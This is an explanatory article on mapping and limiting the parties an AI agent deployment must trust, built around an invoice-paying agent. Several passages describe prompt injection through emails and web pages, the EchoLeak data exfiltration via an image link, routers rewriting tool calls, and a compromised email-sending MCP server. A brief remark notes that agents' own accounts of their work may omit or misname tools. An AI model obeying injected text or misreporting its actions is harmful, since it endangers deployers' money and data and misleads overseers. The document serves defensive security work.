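# Identifying and restricting the parties that an autonomous AI agent must trust

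## What does it mean for an agent deployment to trust a party?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and handle routine paperwork. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that sets it up and is responsible for what it does. The deployer rarely builds every part of the system. One organisation trains the model, another may relay requests to it, and others write the tools, rent out the machine it runs on, or publish the web pages and documents the agent reads. Many of these parties can change what the agent does or see the data it handles, sometimes without the deployer knowing they are involved.

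In computer security, a trusted party is one whose misconduct or error could break a property the deployer wants to protect. Unlike the everyday sense of "trusted", this one applies whether or not the party deserves anyone's confidence.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or sending an email. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this for sometimes hundreds of calls until the model returns an answer. The model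 can therefore act on a file or a bank account only through the harness, and whatever it learns about the task arrives as text in the prompt.

Some of Codex's tools ship with the harness, and some come from the company serving the model. Users add others, usually through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and its development kits are now downloaded more than 400 million times a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own safeguards, and a server can change the list of tools it offers during a session.

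A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) class both skills and MCP tool descriptions as external instructions, and compare them to the third-party scripts that a web page loads. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use it, so a deployer cannot treat every outside text that steers the agent as an attack.

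### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to handle invoices from suppliers. The agent reads the suppliers' emails and uses a skill written by an outside developer to extract the figures from the attached PDFs. It checks each invoice against the company's purchase orders, which it reaches through an MCP server, and searches the web to confirm details such as a supplier's change of address. Its requests to the model go through an API router, which forwards them to one or more model providers, the organisations that serve models. The harness runs on a rented cloud machine, so the cloud company is the agent's host, meaning the party that controls the machines on which the agent's software runs. (In the Model Context Protocol, "host" instead means the application that connects to MCP servers.) When the figures agree, the agent drafts a payment, up to a fixed limit.

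The bank account number on a single invoice appears in the email, the skill's output, the router's traffic in both directions, the rented machine's memory and the draft. At each of those points, somebody outside the company may be able to replace it. The payment limit doesn't prevent this, because it caps the amount but doesn't restrict the recipient.

### Trusted, trustworthy, and who is behind the component

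Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definitions, under which a component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. For example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Similarly, the developer of the PDF skill is trusted whether that developer is a careful professional or a thief, because either could alter the account number. A deployer can identify the trusted parties by studying how the system fits together, but can only estimate from evidence whether they are trustworthy, because that depends on how they will behave.

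A party is a person or organisation that can act, and a component is something a party controls. Security writing often blurs the two. Anderson complains about sentences like "Alice authenticates herself to Bob", which leave unclear whether Alice took part or only her smartcard, which someone else may have borrowed. The difference is greater with agents, because several parties can be behind one component. The parties behind the PDF skill are its author, the operator of the site that distributes it and anyone who takes over the author's account. One party can also be behind several components. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, older documentation for a private AI service, lists what an ordinary cloud AI service relies on: the hardware, the hypervisor (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the operating system, the application code and the model's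 weights. The cloud provider is responsible for at least the hardware and the hypervisor.

Some designs start by identifying the parties. *AgenTEE* (2026), a system for running agents on phones and similar devices, lists the model provider, the agent provider, the application providers, the user and the user's device. It assumes that the providers distrust one another and the device's ordinary operating system, while everyone trusts the processor's security hardware and its firmware. Stating trust assumptions in terms of parties is useful because inspecting a component covers only the version inspected, and the deployment must still trust any party that can replace that component later.

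### Trust is relative to a property

A trusted computing base consists of all the components that must work correctly for a security property to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an official US glossary entry, describes it as all the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) explains that the concept is useful because it separates the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For instance, if a message is digitally signed, a recipient can fetch it from any storage over any network and still confirm who signed it, so the storage and the network are outside the base.

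Lampson and colleagues qualify this. Faulty storage can still withhold the message. The system may then refuse access that it should have granted, but it will not grant access that it should have refused. The storage is therefore trusted to ensure that the right people always get in, but not to keep the wrong people out.

Any list of trusted parties therefore needs to state which security property it covers. *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* makes a similar point about components, saying that it is of little use to ask what the base contains without a threat model. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies confidentiality, integrity and availability to agents. For the invoice agent, these mean that prices and invoices stay private, payments go to the right accounts in the right amounts, and the agent keeps running. Suppose the company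 also sends the agent's logs to an outside storage service, and nothing from that service ever returns to the agent. The service can leak every invoice but cannot alter any payment. A supplier can try prompt injection, which means placing text in an email so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This may cause a wrong payment, but the supplier cannot see other suppliers' prices unless the agent sends them. The cloud company can attack all three properties.

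What belongs in an agent's trusted computing base depends on the property being protected, so published accounts can differ without contradicting each other. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and system prompt, along with the software that confines tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the indexes of private documents. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that checks tool calls as they happen, gives no weight to a model's assurance that an action is safe. A few lines of ordinary code can refuse any draft above the payment limit whatever the model outputs, so the model is outside the base for that property. If the model chooses which account to pay, however, it is inside the base for the property "the right supplier gets the money", as what Christodorescu and colleagues call a probabilistic component. *AGATE* also illustrates how a short list of trusted components can mislead.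 Its mechanisms rely on parts of the surrounding system to intercept calls and deliver genuine approvals, and leaving the rest of the harness out of the declared base does not remove that dependence.

### Szabo's objection to trusted third parties

Designers of security protocols have long assumed a "trusted third party" when they could not solve a problem themselves. Szabo (2001) argues in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* that this assumption adds a weakness to the design, which somebody then has to fix by other means, typically staff, audits and legal agreements that cost far more than code. Szabo had helped to build a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites and email users. Protocol designers had treated reliance on such authorities as a harmless assumption, but Verisign, the most popular one, ended up charging several hundred dollars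 for a certificate, while the protocol's own code cost users a few dollars.

The essay also repeats a suggestion from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". This works well for agents. Saying that a company "trusts its API router" suggests that it chose a good supplier, while saying that it "is vulnerable to its API router" raises the question of whether the convenience is worth the risk.

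Website owners can now get certificates free, so the evidence about price is out of date, but the argument about vulnerability never depended on it. A stronger objection is that some third parties cannot be removed. A company that buys goods has to read what its suppliers send, use a bank to move money, and, unless it runs a model itself, get one from someone who does. Szabo concedes that no protocol is wholly free of assumptions about trusted third parties, and that established institutions such as Visa do valuable work connecting strangers. He also argues that leaving a small security hole open is sometimes better than bringing in a new party to close it. SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, left the first exchange of keys unprotected, while the web's SSL protocol required certificate authorities, and Szabo knew of no SSH user whose privacy had suffered as a result.

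For parties that must stay, Szabo advises writing down what each one is and is not expected to do, then shrinking that role or dividing it among several parties. Mixes, for example, hide who is writing to whom by passing messages through a chain of N relays. This division preserves privacy if any one relay is honest, but messages are delivered only if all N work. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, similarly trusts each resource provider only as far as its declared boundary requires. But that boundary may be very wide. An MCP server that runs as a local program has the rights of the machine account that started it, so a deployer who meant to trust its author with order lookups may have trusted that author with everything the account can reach.

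### Failure sets

Fault-tree analysis gives engineers a precise way to describe this kind of dependence. Bell Labs developed it in the 1960s for a ballistic missile. It starts from a stated failure and works backwards to the events that could produce it, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains. Its central concept is the minimal cut set. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, define a cut set as a set of components that can together cause the system to fail, and a cut set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would be enough. In their example, a computer in use has one data bus, two processors and three memory units. It can keep running after losing one processor or one memory unit, but it fails if it loses the bus, both processors or any two memory units.

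The same idea applies to parties as well as components. A failure set for a property P is a set of parties whose joint misconduct or error would break P, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would do so. A party is singly trusted for P if it forms a minimal failure set alone, and it is not trusted for P if it belongs to no minimal failure set, however much it does in the system.

For the invoice agent, let P be "money goes only to accounts that belong to the company's suppliers". If the bank pays whatever the draft states, the minimal failure sets include {skill author}, {router}, {cloud company} and {bank}, because each can divert a payment alone. Now suppose a clerk keeps a register of suppliers' accounts on a system that the agent cannot write to, and the bank refuses any draft whose account is not in the register. The bank remains singly trusted, but the other three can succeed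 only if the clerk has also entered a false account, so their sets become {skill author, clerk}, {router, clerk} and {cloud company, clerk}.

As far as these parties go, the company is safe if at least one member of every minimal failure set behaves. It can rely on the bank and the clerk. If it can't rely on the clerk, it must rely on the bank, the skill author, the router and the cloud company. Adding one check cut the shortest list of parties it must rely on from four to two.

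In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) prove the corresponding result for cryptographic protocols. For each attack, they list the assumptions that would rule it out. The least a protocol must assume is then any smallest collection containing at least one assumption from every list. There may be several such collections, none weaker than another, and there is only one exactly when each minimal attack has a single assumption that stops it. In their example, B checks that it is talking to A by sending a fresh number for A to sign. Of three plausible assumptions (A's key is safe, B's key is safe, the number is fresh), the one about B's key is unnecessary. Finding the smallest collection is NP-hard and can be very slow for large systems, but a deployer with a dozen parties can do it on paper.

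### The arithmetic, and where it goes wrong

If n singly trusted parties fail independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then P breaks with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ). If P breaks only when all of them fail, the probability is p₁…pₙ. The figures below assume that each party has a 1% chance of failing in a year, an unmeasured value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly chance that P breaks |
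|---|---|---|
| Ten singly trusted parties | 1 − 0.99^10 | 9.56% |
| Nine, plus two that must both fail | 1 − 0.99^9 × 0.9999 | 8.66% |
| Nine | 1 − 0.99^9 | 8.65% |
| Five | 1 − 0.99^5 | 4.90% |
| Two that must both fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.01% |

Ten parties who each look safe together carry a risk of almost one in ten. NASA's quick method of adding the probabilities gives a close upper bound of 10%. Halving the number of parties roughly halves the risk. The second and third rows show that confining a party, so that it can do harm only if another party also fails, reduces the risk almost as much as removing it.

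That last conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the parties fail independently. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of a safeguard that fails only if two events both occur, when the two are really the same event, with a 10% chance of occurring. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1%, but the true figure is 10%. For two parties at 1% each, complete dependence raises the joint risk a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. Dependence lowers the risk from singly trusted parties, since ten that could only fail together would break P in 1% of years instead of 9.56%. Hidden dependence is therefore most harmful where a deployer relies on backups and second checks.

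Several parties can fail from the same cause. A spare part from the same manufacturer may have the same defect. Anderson observes that cloud services can be more reliable on average, but that their failures become bigger and more correlated. The invoice agent's router and MCP server may well sit in the same data centre. Attackers make shared failures more likely, because an intruder who has found a way into one system will try it on similar ones. One party's failure can also cause another's. Anderson's textbook example of a security policy requires two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. If both managers read only the same summary from the agent, one false summary is enough to get both signatures.

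The usual fix is to add the shared cause to the fault tree as a separate event. If the router and the MCP server both depend on one cloud company, and that company could defeat both at once, it belongs on the list as a singly trusted party. Ruijters and Stoelinga caution that no automated method can find such causes from the fault tree alone, because they lie outside it, so someone who knows the system has to look for them.

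## How can every trusted party be found?

A deployer can usually name the parties it chose, such as the company that serves the model, the developers of a few tools, and the firm that rents out the machine. It will have more trouble naming the parties that came with those choices, such as a supplier's own suppliers or whoever can reset an administrator's password. The deployer can find them by starting with what it wants to protect and tracing what that depends on, one dependency at a time.

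### A procedure in five steps

1. Write down the assets and actions to protect, each as a property that either holds or fails. The invoice agent has two main ones: money goes only to accounts that belong to the company's suppliers, and the suppliers' prices stay private.
2. Trace everything that can influence or observe them. For an action, work backwards through each component whose output feeds into it. For a secret, follow every copy from the place where it first appears, and add anything that could make the agent send it elsewhere.
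3. For each component, ask who can change it, who can read what passes through it, who can publish an update to it, and who can recover the account that controls it. The answers should be people or organisations.
4. Ask the same four questions about the components that those parties depend on.
5. End each branch of the search by a fixed stopping rule.

Tracing the invoice agent's payment draft backwards starts at the harness, which creates the draft from a tool call. The router delivers that tool call after a model provider's machines generate it from a prompt. The harness assembles the prompt on the rented machine from the skill's output, the purchase order and some search results. The skill reads the account number from a PDF, which reaches the company through its email provider. The original description of the agent didn't mention the email provider, yet that provider can alter every invoice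 before the agent reads it.

The four questions in step 3 distinguish the parties behind a single component. The parties behind the PDF skill include anyone who controls the author's email address, because that person may be able to reset the author's password on the site that distributes the skill and publish a different version under the same name. Account recovery needs its own question because it can give full control to someone who has no permissions today.

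Candidates for the list can be found with a graph that has an arrow from x to y whenever x can alter y or what y passes on. A party p is a candidate if a path of arrows leads from p to the protected action. For a secret, the arrows follow the data, and the path leads from the secret to p. A path alone doesn't make p a trusted party, because a check along the path may stop p. If every path from p runs through a check that p cannot alter, p belongs only to failure sets that also include someone able to defeat the check.

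Step 4 has no natural end. The cloud company buys processors from a manufacturer, which buys equipment from somebody else. A deployer can stop at a supplier if any of these conditions is met:

- The supplier is already on the list.
- No path leads from the supplier to a protected property.
- The supplier can act only through one listed party, and whatever the deployer would do about the supplier, it would do by removing or confining that party.

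The last condition covers most cases. Suppose the PDF skill uses a library, and the library's author can reach the payment only through the skill. Confining the skill confines both authors, so a separate entry for the library wouldn't change any decision. The skill author's entry then represents everyone behind the skill, so any estimate of its chance of failing must account for all of them.

A supplier that two listed parties both depend on does need its own entry, because its failure could cause both to fail. To find such suppliers, the deployer should write down the main suppliers of every party on the list, even those it doesn't investigate, and look for names that appear more than once.

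To find every trusted party, deployers need facts about the system. They can collect these in four main ways: drawing the data flows, analysing the source code, reading a bill of materials, and watching the agent run.

### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows components as boxes and the data that moves between them as arrows. Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, adapts the technique to agents by sorting their parts into five zones:

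- input surfaces, meaning every channel that brings text to the model
- planning and reasoning
- tool execution
- memory and stored state
- messages between agents

The reviewer places each component in a zone, draws the flows and boundaries, lists every point where an outsider could introduce content, and then follows a concrete attack from one zone to the next. A component can occupy two zones. For example, an MCP server executes tools, but its tool descriptions are also input to the model.

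Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, bases the argument for following paths on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot made public in 2025. In Schneider's account, researchers at Aim Labs sent a user an email with invisible instructions. When the user later asked Copilot to summarise recent emails, it retrieved the message and built an image link whose address contained text from a sensitive email. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent that text to the attacker. A reviewer checking each component separately could have approved them all, because the mailbox required a login, the retrieval step filtered its inputs, access to the model was restricted, and the tools were on an allowlist. Following the path instead puts "anyone who can send this user an email" on the list of parties that can make the assistant disclose data.

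Data flows through an agent's memory are easy to overlook. In Schneider's example, one user's session stores a summary that another user's session reads a few days later. The first user can then influence the second user's agent, though the two never exchange a message. Similarly, Schneider trusts a message from another agent only as much as the least trustworthy input that agent may have read.

Schneider turns the most serious paths into attack trees, which use the same "and" and "or" branches as fault trees. In one tree, stealing a developer's passwords through an MCP server requires four conditions: the developer installs a bad server, its instructions reach the model, its process can read the passwords, and the data has a way out. Asking who could bring about each condition gives the failure sets.

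A diagram shows only what the people drawing it know about. The five zones also follow text through the agent's loop, so the router and the rented machine have no zone of their own, although either can alter everything the agent does. Schneider covers infrastructure at the end of the review, with a seven-layer checklist from the Cloud Security Alliance. A deployer listing parties should include the router and the rented machine in the diagram from the start.

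### Analysing the source code

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can find connections that people forgot to include in a diagram. But ordinary static analysis tools miss much of what matters in an agent. For example, they treat "tools=[send_email]" as a plain list, while the framework (the library the developer uses to build the agent) treats it as permission for the model to send email.

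*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that interprets such lines. It turns a program into an Agent Dependency Graph with six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory, and control policies such as a required human approval. Three kinds of edge connect them. Component edges record what belongs to an agent, control-flow edges record which tools or other agents it may call, and data-flow edges record where information can travel.

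In the researchers' example, one agent searches the web and can hand its work to another that sends email. The two share a stored session, and the email tool requires approval. The graph contains a path from the web search, through the handover and the approval, to the outgoing email, even though no ordinary function call connects these steps. Since nobody can predict which tool a model will call, the graph includes every path the program permits, so it can contain paths that never occur.

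AgentFlow covers Python programs written with five frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. On a sample of 60 projects, it recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agent-Wiz, an earlier tool, recovered 4 nodes and no edges. Agentic Radar recovered 2.5 nodes and 2 edges, and it failed on 29 projects. These counts don't measure accuracy.

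Wang and colleagues then searched 5,399 public agent programs for "prompt-to-tool" risks, in which text from a prompt can affect a sensitive tool call. The search reports a triple (p, a, c) when three conditions hold:

- prompt source p can reach agent a along data-flow edges
- agent a can reach sensitive tool c along control-flow edges
- a passes arguments to c

It found such risks in 238 projects, or 4.4%, with 4,357 separate findings. The tool at the end of the path could send data outside in 129 of the projects, reach files in 74, query a database in 42 and run commands or code in 41.

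Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reported risks by hand and found that 73 were real. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but led to a fairly harmless tool, such as one that could only read a file. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found 9 risks that AgentFlow had missed, mostly because the developers had written their own wrappers or attached tools while the program was running. The graph is therefore good evidence that a path exists but less reliable for ruling one out.

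Source code is further limited as a way to list parties because some dependencies aren't in it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a single environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, can redirect most agents to a different model service. The invoice agent's code could specify OpenAI while every request goes to the router. Wang and colleagues also leave out finished products such as Claude Code, which many deployers use without writing their own agent program.

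### Reading the bill of materials

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application or system. In July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners abroad published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced a US list from 2021.

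An inventory of an AI system needs to list more than software packages. Voluntary guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) add information on models, datasets, infrastructure and the flow of data between components, including any outside services the system calls. They recommend naming each model's producer and allow several names, since one company may train a model and another fine-tune it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the group calls such a list "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

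Researchers have proposed several formats specifically for agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, outlines an Agent Bill of Materials that covers whatever influences an agent's behaviour. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, concentrate on what an agent has permission to do. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, describe the tools that an MCP server offers. (SkillBOM, a related proposal, deals with the hidden dependencies of skills.)

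| Format | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Agent Bill of Materials (Chu) | Model name, provider, version and hash; origin and hash of the system prompt; initial memory; each tool's name, version, hash, permissions, signature and last audit; software packages |
| AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir) | The agent's owner and purpose; model; prompts; tools and their side effects; memory and data; orchestration; autonomy and approvals; links to other agents; logs; provenance |
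| Semantic MCP-BOM (Hao and Tan) | Tool descriptions and parameters; labels on high-risk parameters; whether a tool supplies protected data or can send it out; trust boundaries; validation rules; audit support; run-time traces (optional) |

Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format, AgentRiskBOM, and then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval. Their software recognised all 33. This shows only that the software can detect changes to a description. If a supplier changes its server without telling anyone, the description stays the same and the software detects nothing. They also scored formats on 16 kinds of information, and AgentRiskBOM got 14 points while an ordinary SBOM got 1. These scores are weak evidence that AgentRiskBOM is better, because it was designed to record most of the 16.

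Hao and Tan tested which descriptive fields help to find four common mistakes in MCP servers, such as leaving the recipient of a message unrestricted. A list of components alone revealed none of the 12 mistakes present, and neither did the tools' parameter definitions. The full set of fields revealed all 12 but also raised 9 false alarms in the 12 cases without a mistake. The basic lists could hardly have done better, because they lack the fields the checks need. The result still matters to a deployer who has only a list of package names and versions.

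A deployer can check a downloaded model for changes by computing a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. It can't do this for a closed model, because the provider never hands over the weights. Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. As Chu acknowledges, the deployer then depends on the provider's honesty. The certificate identifies who made the statement but gives the deployer no way to check it.

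Even where a deployer can compute a hash, it doesn't show whether a change to the code is malicious. Chu recounts how a compromised MCP server for sending email through Postmark secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages. A recorded hash would have shown that the code had changed, but a legitimate bug fix also changes the hash. The deployer therefore has to inspect the change, or know who published it and whether to rely on them.

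Newer formats are meant to stay current as a system runs. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, from a non-profit that publishes security standards, calls for an update whenever an agent is added or removed or its capabilities change. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces a format, due in autumn 2026, that can record trust boundaries, data flows, and an agent's declared behaviour alongside its observed behaviour.

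### Watching the agent run

Network logs, name lookups and tool-call logs show what the agent contacts and does, which may differ from its documentation. A name lookup is a computer's request to turn a domain name into a numerical address. It often reveals more about which service the agent is contacting than the connection that follows, because many unrelated services share the same addresses.

Canale and Soulis studied how to find agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. As evidence that the problem is common, they cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments. In it, 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. Their detector compares connections and recent name lookups with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It also reads configuration files, installation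 records and the settings that redirect model requests.

The researchers tested the detector on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary workloads, some of which behaved exactly like an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour, such as "holds an encrypted connection and runs commands", flagged every one of these lookalikes. The detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the five repetitions. The test used one workstation, and the researchers consider it too small to rank detectors, but it gives a good reason to record which service a program contacts as well as how it behaves.

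Timing was the detector's main weakness. When a model provider used the same IP addresses as other companies, the detector could identify the provider only while Windows had the name lookup cached, which lasted one to five minutes. About one scan in three caught an agent that ran on and off. A deployer watching its own agent has an easier task, because it knows where the agent runs and can log every lookup and connection continuously.

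Even a complete network log shows only the parties the agent connects to directly. If the agent calls models through a router, the log contains the router's name whichever model answers, but not the names of any further routers behind it. A model running on the same machine produces no outside traffic.

Tool-call logs record part of what happens inside the agent. Hao and Tan rely on them rather than on the agent's own account of its work, which may omit or misname the tools it used. In one of their tests, an attacker's chosen destination for a message appeared only inside an image, and the agent extracted and used it in all five runs. The descriptive fields in the bill of materials recorded that the server handled images and could send messages, but only the log showed that the agent had used text from the image as the destination. The invoice agent has the same weakness if it reads scanned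 invoices, since an account number in an image can end up in a payment.

Logs can also keep an inventory current. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a design for monitoring a company's AI systems, regularly compares the sources of incoming logs with a register. When a source isn't in the register, the software creates an entry marked for review and prompts an administrator to assign an owner. It can find only systems that already send logs to a service it monitors.

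A log covers only what happened while somebody was recording, so finding some trusted parties requires asking who could act. The site that distributes the PDF skill may do nothing unusual for a year and then replace the skill overnight, and a cloud employee who copies the machine's memory leaves no entry in the agent's log.

### From components to the people who control them

All four methods mainly find components. Chu's sample entry for an MCP server gives its name, version, hash, permissions, signature and date of last audit. A deployer could fill in all six and still not know who can publish the next version. AgentRiskBOM goes further by recording the agent's owner and how changes to its prompts are controlled, but its fields for tools cover source, permissions and side effects, not who administers them. The G7 guidelines name the producer, meaning whoever made the component, but control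 can pass to someone else when a project changes hands, a company is sold or an attacker takes over an account.

For example, the invoice agent's settings identify the router by a domain name. Whoever controls that name's account at the registrar, the firm that registers it, can point the name at another machine. Certificate authorities normally issue a certificate to anyone who can prove control of a name, so the impostor can get a valid one, and the agent connects without warning. Every hash in the bill of materials still matches, because no file on the company's machine has changed.

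A certificate authority can also do harm by issuing a false certificate, through error or under pressure. A false certificate doesn't redirect traffic, so an attacker would also need help from someone who can, such as a network operator. These two parties together form a failure set, while the holder of the domain account forms one alone.

If the harness installs new versions automatically, anyone who can publish a release must also be trusted, because they can change the software that enforces the payment limit. Administrators can often change how that software behaves through its settings. The agent must also trust anyone who can recover a publisher's or administrator's account, such as an email provider, a phone company that can move a number to a new SIM card, or a help desk that resets passwords.

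Suppliers may reasonably refuse to name their administrators, because a published list would help attackers choose targets and would soon be out of date. But for an outside supplier, the deployer needs to know only the organisations and roles involved. For example, "any of the router company's engineers with release rights, using accounts that recover by email" is specific enough to act on. The deployer can find out exactly who has access to its own accounts.

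The deployer can add four columns to whichever inventory it already has, one for each question in step 3. Package sites often list a package's maintainers, public certificate logs show which authorities have issued certificates for a domain, and an account's settings page shows how its owner can recover it. Contracts also help. Canale and Soulis note that organisations subject to European data protection law must already know which processors receive personal data, so the legal department may already have part of the list.

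### The invoice agent's trusted parties

The table applies the procedure to the invoice agent before the company adds any restrictions. The bank pays whatever the draft states, and there is no separate register of suppliers' accounts. The skill's scripts and the MCP server run on the rented machine with the full rights of the agent's account, including internet access. In the last column, "payments" means that the party could by itself send money to an account that doesn't belong to a supplier, and "prices" means that it could by itself disclose what suppliers charge.

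| Party | How it entered | What it can read | What it can change | Singly trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, and anyone who can use their mailboxes | They send invoices | Their own invoices and any replies | Account numbers and text in emails and PDFs | Payments; prices too if the model obeys injected text |
| Email provider | Carries the company's mail | All invoices | Any email before the agent reads it | Payments and prices |
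| Skill author | A developer installed the skill | PDFs and anything the agent's account can reach | Extracted figures and the account's files | Payments and prices |
| Operator of the skill site | Distributes the skill | Nothing directly | The next version of the skill | Payments and prices |
| MCP server's developer | A developer installed the server | Purchase orders and anything the agent's account can reach | Order data and the account's files | Payments and prices |
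| Search company | The agent searches the web | Search queries | Which results the agent receives | Payments and prices, if the model obeys injected text |
| Publishers of web pages | Search results lead to them | Requests for their pages | The text of those pages | Payments and prices, if the model obeys injected text |
| API router | The company directed model requests to it | Every prompt and response | Every prompt and response | Payments and prices |
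| Model provider | The router forwards requests to it | Every prompt it receives | Every tool call it returns | Payments and prices |
| Model's trainer, if a different organisation | The provider serves its model | Nothing directly | How the model responds | Payments and prices |
| Harness developer | The company installed the harness | Everything the agent handles | Every tool call and limit | Payments and prices |
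| Cloud company | Rents out the machine | The machine's memory and disk | Anything on the machine | Payments and prices |
| Bank | Makes the payments | Recipients and amounts | Recipients and amounts | Payments |
| Registrar of the router's domain | The router company registered its name there | Nothing until it redirects traffic | Where the agent's requests go | Payments and prices |
| Certificate authorities | The operating system accepts their certificates | Nothing directly | Who can pass as the router | Neither alone; both with a network operator's help |
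| The company's account administrators | The company employs them | Everything in the accounts they manage | Settings, keys and limits | Payments and prices |
| Log storage service | The company sends it the agent's logs | Everything in the logs | Nothing that the agent reads | Prices |

Thirteen of the 17 parties are singly trusted for payments whatever the model does. Two more become singly trusted if the model obeys text planted in a search result. If each of the 13 has the same illustrative 1% yearly risk, and failures are independent, the yearly chance of a misdirected payment is 12.2%. Counting only the skill author, the router, the cloud company and the bank would have given 3.9%, because that list leaves out the other singly trusted parties.

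Asking who controls each component revealed the skill site's operator, the registrar, the certificate authorities and the administrators. An ordinary bill of materials would list none of them. Under the stopping rule, several rows also stand for more than one party. The harness developer's row includes the people who wrote the packages that the harness uses, and the cloud company's row includes the makers of its processors.

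If we look for names that occur twice, we find the email provider again. If the company's accounts with the router, the cloud company and the bank all allow a password reset by email, the provider can take over any of them. A clerk's register of suppliers' accounts has the same weakness if the clerk can reset the password by email. The email provider could then enter a false account and send a matching invoice, so it would remain singly trusted for payments. The register protects against the provider only if the clerk's account is recovered by a method that doesn't use the company's email.

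## Who can read or change the traffic between an agent and its model?

The invoice agent's API router can read and alter every prompt and response. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the router is at one end of the encrypted connection.

### Two encrypted connections

If an agent connects directly to a model provider, TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, protects the traffic all the way. With a router, there are two separate TLS connections:

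1. The agent connects to the router and sends its request, along with a key that identifies the deployer as a customer.
2. The router decrypts the request, reads which model the agent wants and chooses a provider.
3. The router opens its own connection to that provider and forwards the request, usually with a different key.
4. The provider runs the model and returns the response to the router.
5. The router decrypts the response and sends it to the agent over the first connection.

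The router therefore holds everything in plain text, including any password the agent has read from a file. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's response into the text that a person reads and the fields that the harness acts on, such as a tool's name and arguments. A router's operator who alters one of those fields changes what the agent does, even if the text stays the same. The deployer let the router read the traffic so that it could forward it, but nothing in the protocol prevents the router from also changing it. The operator doesn't need to break any encryption or trick the model, which may have given a good answer.

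People accept this because a router lets them switch to another model when one fails, spread their requests, pay less and use one key for many providers, as Crosley (2026) explains in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. Routers are especially common in regions where direct access is restricted or expensive. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

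Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own key. Applications popular on a router tend to support routers, so the share among all agents may be lower.

### Routers behind routers

A router can forward requests to another router. Crosley repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company running the model. All four can read and alter the traffic, but the developer configured only the reseller.

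Dragos, a security company, found a way to see some of these hidden hops. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos sent two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. When a request was slightly faulty, each router wrapped the error from the hop behind it in its own error message. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

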